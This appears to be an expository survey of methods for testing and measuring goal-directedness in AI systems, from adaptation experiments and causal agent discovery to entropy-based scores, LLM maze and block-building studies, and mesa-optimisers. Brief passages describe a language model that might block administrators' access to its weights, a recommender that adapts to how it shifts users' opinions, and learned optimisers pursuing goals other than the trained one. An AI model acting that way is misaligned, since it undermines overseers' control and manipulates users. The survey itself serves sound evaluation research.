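| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Slip reversed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Less ice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | 18% | Right |

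If the mouse switches to the left both when the cheese moves and when the slip reverses, its choice depends on what that choice leads to. In the last two rows, a mouse that cares only about cheese should still go right, so a test has to include changes that make a different action best.

Now suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half the trials, wherever it ends up. Either choice now gets the mouse cheese 50% of the time, so reversing the slip doesn't change its chances. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice. If it kept adapting, that would suggest it wanted to be in a particular square for some other reason.

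The test assumes that the mouse knows about the changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn of them over repeated trials, with the experimenter measuring its policy once learning has settled. This requirement is looser than in the rat experiments. A mouse with no foresight could meet it by trying left a few times, finding more cheese there and forming a new habit.

### Two algorithms for finding agents

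Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure that doesn't require specifying in advance which part of a system is the agent. It starts with a list of variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it finds cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the rule that determines it from its direct causes. The mechanism for the position is the slip probability, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Pushing the mouse left on one trial changes a variable, its position, while permanently changing the ice, so that the mouse can learn about it, changes a mechanism.

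One algorithm maps the dependencies among a system's variables and mechanisms. The experimenter takes two items from the combined list, holds everything else fixed, varies one and watches the other. If the other ever changes, the algorithm draws an arrow to it from the item that was varied. In the mouse example, it draws arrows to the mouse's policy from the slip probability and from the placement of the cheese.

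The same algorithm then separates final goals from instrumental ones by checking each arrow between mechanisms in two ways:

1. Cut the effects of the variable at the start of the arrow on everything downstream of it. If the mechanism at the other end still responds, that variable may matter for its own sake.
2. Cut the downstream effects of the variable at the end of the arrow. If its mechanism still responds, it wasn't adapting because of any consequence.

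The arrow from the ice fails the first check because the mouse ignores the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The arrow from the cheese passes both checks. The second check rules out cases like a sign on the wall that shows where the cheese usually is. The sign changes whenever the experimenter moves the cheese, but it would do so even if nobody could read it.

The other algorithm uses the arrows that passed to label the variables. A variable is a decision if one of these arrows points to its mechanism, and a final goal if one starts from its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by these arrows belong to the same agent. So the mouse's choice is a decision, cheese is its final goal, and position is only a means to the cheese.

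"Final" here means final among the variables the experimenter listed. If the experimenter had left out cheese, the test would have identified position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When all three are listed, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the readings makes the thermometer the goal, and leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. The advice to fix the outcome variables beforehand therefore applies to this test too.

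The procedure can expose influence that a designer has missed. Earlier work proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions will change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

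#### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram, given five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, and no two agents share a goal.
2. Every agent responds to every change with a policy that is best for it.
3. If several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the same one. Otherwise a mouse with nothing at stake might switch sides for no reason, and the switch would look like a response to the ice.
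4. Only decisions adapt because of what happens downstream.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agent is aware of it.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. For example, if a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure labels them as one agent. For current language-model agents, the second assumption looks harder to satisfy, because an agent that makes mistakes may fail to adapt to a change that affects its goal. The procedure can still find decisions under looser conditions, though it may also identify decisions that aren't there. These conditions still require that the change alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond.

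### Deciding which system to test

The verdict depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss the cases below.

| System | Change in what its actions do | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | The pipe is wider | No |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No |
| Thermostat with its designer | The same, and the designer knows | Yes, with a different thermostat |
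| Trained policy, now frozen | Its actions have new effects | In general, no |
| Training process | The same, during training | Yes, with a different policy |
| Person | Someone explains the change | Usually |

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the training process counts as an agent but the policy it produces generally doesn't. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

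The result also depends on how finely the system is divided into parts. In a common training design called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so at this level of detail there are two agents. If the list of variables leaves out the exchange between them, the procedure finds one agent whose goal is reward.

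Freezing a policy doesn't always stop it from adapting. The route service avoids a closed bridge without any change to its code because it receives news of the closure as input. A frozen policy fails the test when information about the change doesn't reach it, or when it doesn't use that information.

A system can also pass this test without forecasting anything. A training process that tries out actions and strengthens those that score well will eventually produce a new policy after the actions' effects change, without having predicted any results. It satisfies the definition in *Discovering Agents*, but it is pseudo-consequentialist at best. The rats that had to encounter the bad pellets again before they changed their behaviour are a similar case. An evaluator who wants evidence of planning should therefore check whether the system adapts before it has experienced the new results of its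 own actions.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, are set in training and stay the same in ordinary use. The model can still act on a rule it has just read, and Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) count this as adaptation in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They adopt Kenton and colleagues' definition, call it "functional agency", and divide it into three abilities: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. A thermostat has only the first. They credit a language model with all three, but rate its representation of outcomes at the lowest level, as correlations between prompts and responses.

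*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that changes in a model's outputs don't show that it has lastingly changed itself, and that adaptation doesn't imply agency. A model may adjust its answers without having permission or means to act on the outside world.

Suppose a language model plays the mouse's game by text, is told in its prompt that the ice now reverses most moves, and answers "left". Its policy has changed if "policy" means the rule it follows for the rest of this conversation, but not if it means the complete rule from everything it reads to what it writes. Both descriptions are accurate, so the evaluator has to say whether the claim is about the model with a particular prompt, the weights alone or the training process.

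Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, suggest checking whether a change in behaviour survives in a new conversation with nothing carried over. It will survive if it is in the model's weights, but not if it was only in the text of the earlier conversation. They also recommend comparing the model with an identical copy that didn't receive the new information, and repeating the comparison because language models choose their words partly at random.

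### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments close to this kind of test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model moved through small grid mazes, which it saw in full as text with one symbol per square. At each step it chose up, down, left or right, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

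The first test used 300 random grids, with ten runs on each. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. On completely open grids every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes make different moves correct while leaving the task equally hard, so a memorised sequence of moves would no longer work. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

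The experiments with keys varied whether a key was useful. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key so that the door would open when the model came near. The model reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

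A planner that optimised only for reaching the goal quickly would have had no reason to detour for the key. In most runs the model left the key alone, so its behaviour depended largely on whether the key was useful. The pickup rate measures the exceptions only roughly, because the model picks up a key automatically whenever it enters the key's square, even on its way elsewhere. The 75% figure is better evidence of attraction to the key, but fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal, and it isn't clear how many of those would have gone towards the key by chance.

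A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. Arghal and colleagues ran 100 pairs of trials, with and without the key.

| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | Not applicable |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key drew the model towards its route, and that this bias lowered the success rate. The evidence that the key attracted the model is fairly good. An agent with no preference would take each route about half the time, so a rate of 67.3% over about 100 independent runs is unlikely to be chance. A stronger test would compare that rate with how often the model took the same route when there was no key, but the published results don't include that figure. The evidence that the bias lowered the success rate is weaker, because the difference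 was about four runs in a hundred.

They suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association, which would be something like a habit, sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. However, the prompt for these grids also explained how keys and doors work and showed an example grid with both, so the prompt alone could have drawn the model's attention to keys. The model also ran at its "low" reasoning setting, because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning on large or dense grids, and the results may not hold for a model that reasons longer.

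Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to reconstruct a blurry map of the grid, with the agent and the goal in roughly the right positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so some apparent failures may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map. But the model's moves fit the real grid better overall than they fit the reconstruction, which means the reconstruction misses some of the information the model had. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers at once always did.

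### When the test gives the wrong answer

#### The system doesn't know about the change

A mouse that hasn't discovered that the cheese has moved will keep going right and appear to act from habit. The experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that the animal has learned of the change. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* provides such evidence for rats. After the food was devalued, the rats visited the food tray less than the control rats did, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad, yet they pressed the lever as before.

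An evaluator can ask a language model what it believes about its surroundings. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using the same model in a similar grid with a key and a door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to go that way. They asked these questions in separate runs, so the correct answers show only that the model could work out where the walls were. It may not have done so when it chose its move.

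#### The system can't work out what to do

Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which most squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. The researchers dropped the hidden grids from the study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the skill to reach the goal or weren't pursuing it.

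Schulz and Scheuber draw a related distinction between an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. To test for the ability, an evaluator could show the system the changed grid and ask directly for the shortest route. If the system can't find it, its failure to adapt is weak evidence about whether it was pursuing the goal. Some graded measures of goal-directedness take skill into account in this way.

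#### The system responds to a cue

A rat may press less after an injection because it feels ill or has come to dislike the whole chamber. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that such effects had confounded earlier studies. To control for them, the experimenters gave some rats the same injection without pairing it with the drink. Those rats kept pressing as before, so the injection alone had not reduced their pressing.

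Language models pose a further problem because the text that tells them about a change can also suggest how to respond. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics when they affect people in experiments. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out the possibility that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. In the mouse's game, a model might answer "left" on reading that the slip has reversed because the answer usually changes in puzzles that mention a change.

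The rows of the mouse table where the best choice stays the same can serve as a control. If the prompt states that the slip has reversed and the cheese has moved, a model that switches at any mention of a change will go left, while one that works out the outcomes will go right. To test why a model collects the useless key, an experimenter could replace the letter K and the word "key" with arbitrary labels and remove the explanation of doors from the prompt. If the model then stopped collecting the object, the original wording probably caused the behaviour.

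## Measuring how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal

The adaptation test separates systems that respond when the effects of their actions change from those that don't. It doesn't measure how strongly a mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese if the mouse goes the right way four times out of five. Researchers have proposed several scores for this, most of them based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

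### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we rely on what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without opening it up. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would serve those desires if its beliefs were true. Someone who takes this stance towards the route service can say that it "wants" the car at the ferry terminal and "believes" that the bridge is closed, and can predict without reading its code that it will avoid the bridge.

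Dennett holds that we can justifiably ascribe a goal to a machine when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, even if we haven't first found the goal inside it. But the goal has to add something to our predictions. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to be there, but physics gives the same prediction more easily, so Dennett doesn't credit the lectern with desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 summary of his position for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and debate a question of degree instead.

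### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by a function that it optimises. They then ask which kind of description better predicts what the system does.

They discuss some of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the set temperature". The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is best described as an agent. Described as a device, it's a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. However, the network can play well without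 searching ahead, so it could count as an agent by this measure without being a consequentialist agent in the AI-safety sense.

To compare the descriptions, let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

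Each agent description names a goal and assumes that the system takes one of the best actions for that goal, except when it makes random errors at a certain rate. The calculation averages over all possible error rates, so an agent can make frequent errors.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small maze in which a triangle moved among four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it. An agent could have the goal of reaching one balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

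| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

The difference between the columns is the natural log of the odds. For the straight run the difference is about 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are $e^{6.85}$, or more than 900 to 1. The random triangle is classed as a device with 92% probability, but only because both explanations fit it poorly and the agent explanation fits slightly worse.

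The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only if the agent descriptions allow for a change of goal. When they didn't, the agent figure was 92.1 and the device explanation was more probable. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on which explanations the observer thought to include.

#### The rock in the pipe

The rock that blocks a pipe by accident, which Kenton and colleagues use to motivate their causal definition of agents, is a difficult case for any method that looks only at how well a goal fits. Suppose the rock could have had any of 1,000 diameters and exactly one of them stops the water. We can treat the diameter as a single action. A device description with no reason to favour any size gives the observed diameter a probability of 1/1,000. An agent description with the goal "block this pipe" gives it a probability of 1/2, after averaging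 over all error rates from 0 to 1. The probability that the rock is an agent is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.001}\approx 0.998.$$

Part of the error comes from starting with even odds. Very few rocks are trying to block anything, and people mostly notice the ones that got stuck, so an observer with more sensible starting odds would need much stronger evidence that the rock has a goal. But the rock's behaviour does fit the goal of blocking the pipe, and watching it for another year wouldn't reveal that the fit is accidental. To find that out, somebody would have to widen the pipe and see whether the rock still blocks it.

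### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but drop the comparison between agents and devices. They score how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does, and call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy measures unpredictability, and for a choice between two options it is highest when each has a probability of one half.

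Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse notices which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. There is no ice in this version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a goal. Here it is a utility function that gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
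3. Measure how well each of these policies predicts what the mouse does, subtract the result for random guessing, and keep the best score.

The second step gives a prediction that assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. If a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, the least committal policy is to go towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. The mouse could also reach 80% by always finding the cheese on the right and finding it 60% of the time on the left, but wanting cheese gives it no reason to favour one side. The method includes a policy for every level of success because a system can pursue a goal without being good at it.

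In the third step, a prediction scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a policy goes towards the cheese with probability *q*, its average advantage over a coin toss in predicting this mouse is

$$0.8\ln q+0.2\ln(1-q)-\ln\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| *q* | Advantage over a coin toss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.24 |

The best prediction is *q* = 0.8, so the mouse scores 0.19. Predicting that the mouse almost always goes to the cheese does worse than a coin toss, because it gives each wrong turn a very low probability. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, since the policy with *q* = 1 predicts it without error, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

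A mouse that always goes right also scores 0, although its behaviour is completely predictable. It gets the cheese half the time, and the least committal policy with that success rate is a coin toss, so the goal of getting cheese doesn't help to predict which way the mouse will go.

#### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the size of the numbers in a utility function is arbitrary. A simpler method would put the utility function into a standard formula for noisy choice, which makes better options more likely. Doubling all the utilities would then make a mouse that always makes the best choice look more goal-directed, even though its goal is the same.

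They also prove that the score is never negative and is 0 for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches this maximum if every decision has a single best action and the system always takes it. A mouse that made ten perfect choices between left and right could therefore score 6.9. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable.

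Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. For example, a mouse whose movements don't affect the weather scores 0 for the goal of making it rain.

These proofs imply that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. The policies built in the second step include the one with the lowest possible success rate, which predicts the cheese-avoider perfectly. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese" without changing the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. For a signed score, they suggest making the number negative whenever the system does worse than random. An evaluator testing for a harmful goal would want the sign, because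 otherwise a system that reliably prevents the harm gets the same score as one that reliably causes it.

#### Easy goals and intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal for reaching a target area in a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. As they enlarged the target, making it easier to reach, the score for the stated goal fell, although every policy was still optimal. When many policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is directed at it. The score stayed higher when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the policies always went to the nearest part of the target and so fitted a narrower goal.

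"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that if a system affects a final outcome only through some earlier variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. An evaluator can therefore look for evidence of a goal about next week in how the system affects events tomorrow. However, the score can't distinguish a goal the system has for its own sake from one that is only a means. Kenton and colleagues' procedure is designed to make that distinction.

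The score depends on which variables the evaluator chooses. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also point out that a low score may only mean that the evaluator left out the variable the system's behaviour is directed at.

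### Separating effort from ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the wrong way one time in five while trying as hard as it can. Another mouse might smell perfectly well and not care much. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives both of them 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a score that allows for ability:

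$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual return}-\text{random return}}{\text{return with full use of abilities}-\text{random return}}$$

The return is whatever the task rewards. A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, whose heights are 6, 8 and 10 cm. A random pair averages 16 cm and the best pair makes 18 cm. The system doesn't know the heights and has to measure them with an unreliable ruler. Here are invented results for two models:

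| | Model good at measuring | Model bad at measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Expected tower with full use of abilities | 17.8 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Actual average tower | 16.9 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |

The first model builds taller towers but uses only half of its advantage over chance. (If a model's abilities gave it no advantage at all, the formula would divide by zero and there would be no score.)

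#### The block-building tests

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve by testing it on parts of the task separately. For the tower task, they ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

They used four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

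- In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements.
- In the cognitive-effort task, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to build those towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
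- The combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, though the shortfall was within the uncertainty.

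The models often fell short in measuring the blocks. Each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and the models were told they could measure a block any number of times. A 9 cm block and an 8.5 cm block come out in the wrong order about a third of the time with one measurement each, and about one time in twenty with sixteen each. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

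Everitt and colleagues tested whether the longer text of the larger tasks explained the drop, and found that it didn't. The score also didn't simply follow skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait.

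Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than it could have.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score may mean that the model is pursuing another goal. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and measuring each block only once might serve that goal. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model was already making less than full effort when the researchers tested its measuring, they would have underestimated its abilities and given it too high a score.

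Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on models released in 2026, so the scores are best read as a record of eight models from early 2025. The scores exclude "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues are more recent, but they compare a model's moves with the best possible ones, so they don't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort.

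### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They raise two kinds of objection. The technical ones, which are weaker, include two examples of a mouse in a grid. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so moving at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and they infer that every mouse there is pursuing cheese as well as possible. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

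MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 in both cases. If every choice leads to the same utility, the least committal policy is a coin toss, which is also the baseline it is compared with, so it has no advantage. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the 0 for the missing cheese, but reply that 0 is then the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That's true, but only because the measure counts none of them as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that such technical problems could easily be fixed.

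Their conceptual objection, that the same behaviour can fit many goals equally well, is harder to answer. A mouse that always reaches the cheese might want that particular piece or any cheese, including cream cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later. It scores 0.69 for "get the cheese", and also for "get something yellow" if nothing else in the grid is yellow. Adding a yellow sponge would separate those two goals, but someone can always describe the goal in more detail and produce two more that fit equally well.

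They also object to treating the system as the only agent. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese and can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. Modelling these expectations exactly soon takes too much computation, and a score that ignores them may predict behaviour badly. This is a practical concern for AI agents that interact with people and each other.

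Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it, not a property of the system itself. They would rather put systems in realistic simulations and observe how goal-directed behaviour arises. They accept that scores may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

An evaluator can accept most of this and still use the scores, because measuring behaviour against a stated goal doesn't require the system to have an objective goal. Two people who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will both find that the mouse scores 0.19 for getting cheese, even if they disagree about what the mouse really wants.

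Evaluators often already know which goal to test for. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might try to block administrators' access to its weights. An evaluator worried about this can use access to the server as the outcome variable. Whether the model also has some deeper goal doesn't matter much, since blocking access would be a problem either way.

The reply is less helpful when nobody knows which goal to look for. MacDermott and colleagues can search over every utility function on a chosen set of variables. For the cheese, there are effectively only three: preferring to get it, preferring not to get it, and being indifferent. But someone still has to choose the variables, and a system whose goal depends on other variables may get a low score.

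### Predicting behaviour in new situations

People usually want to know a system's goal to predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well an observer can do this from past behaviour. They assume that the observer knows what the system is maximising, that the system always takes the action it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the environment where it was observed. Even under these generous assumptions, its behaviour in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

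Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common types that no one can tell apart. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure. B works for both of these types, and A works for only one. Suppose all patients start taking a second drug, which gives everyone that same blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

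It depends on what the AI believes about the other three types, whose blood pressure the drug would change. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything observed so far:

| Share of patients who become healthy | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

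An AI with the first model would choose B and one with the second would choose A. An observer who had watched the AI treat a million patients without the second drug couldn't tell which model it had.

The observations do narrow the possibilities. At worst for B, the AI believes that A would work for all three of the other types and B for none. The advantage of B would then be

$$\tfrac{2}{5}-\tfrac{4}{5}=-0.4.$$

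At best for B, the AI believes the reverse, and the advantage would be

$$\tfrac{5}{5}-\tfrac{1}{5}=0.8.$$

Without any observations, the range would have been −1 to 1. The observations narrow it, but it still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The answer would be clearer if the new situation were more like the old one. Suppose nine patients in ten already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that B worked for eight of those nine and A for three. The outcome would then be unknown for only one patient in ten, so B's advantage would be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something has changed and nobody knows how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice.

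They then relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. Suppose the AI has its own notion of health, and a patient who is healthy by the official marker is also healthy by the AI's notion at least 90% of the time. The calculated range for B's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the AI's notion with the marker, the range is again −1 to 1. Training that rewards the official marker gives some reason to expect a connection, but an observer has to assume how strong it is.

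These limits also apply to the goal-directedness scores. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score covers only the situations in which the system was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. A high score for a harmless goal in testing is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do in conditions the tests didn't include.

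Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can narrow down what a system might choose by watching it in several environments, provided its beliefs are accurate in each. Knowing something about the causes at work also helps. For the medical AI, the obvious remedy is a trial in which some patients take the second drug. If the AI also learned from the trial, an observer could use the results to work out which treatment it would choose.

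## Looking inside for a model of consequences and a search over plans

The medical AI's record fitted two different world models. A good record can also come from a system that has no world model and repeats rules that worked before. To tell such a system from a planner, we have to examine how it produces its behaviour. Some researchers try to prove that any system with certain abilities must contain certain parts, and others look for those parts inside trained networks.

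### Systems that repeat what worked

Arbital's main example of a pseudo-consequentialist is natural selection. Spiders weave webs, roughly speaking, because webs catch prey, but nothing predicted that they would. Spiders whose webs caught more prey left more descendants, and after millions of years the surviving DNA builds animals that look designed for what they achieve.

Natural selection's difference from planning becomes clear when the environment changes. Human DNA didn't immediately adapt when people began to use birth control, because it still reflects what led to children in the ancestral environment. A designer who could forecast the pill's effects could have changed the design as soon as they heard about it.

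A program that has learned Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and may only repeat the kinds of moves that led to wins. According to Arbital, we can still regard its moves as happening because they will lead to a win, as long as the game stays fairly constant.

If a programmer puts a wall in the middle of the Pong court, the program will send the paddle to where the ball used to arrive. But a planner whose world model leaves out walls would also miss the ball, and a program trained on thousands of courts with different walls may have learned rules that work on a new court without forecasting. Broader training therefore makes it harder to tell a planner from a rule-follower by behavior alone.

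### Optimisers defined by their structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, avoid this difficulty by defining an optimiser solely by its internal structure. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. The person who designed it was an optimiser, because they searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

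The same distinction applies to machine learning. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. The network it produces usually isn't one. An image classifier, for example, can be very accurate without searching for anything. But training could also produce a network that runs a planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below").

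A learned optimiser's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose they reward a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and both would earn full reward. If the developers then paint the doors blue and add some red objects, a program that learned to search for red things will efficiently find those objects instead of the doors.

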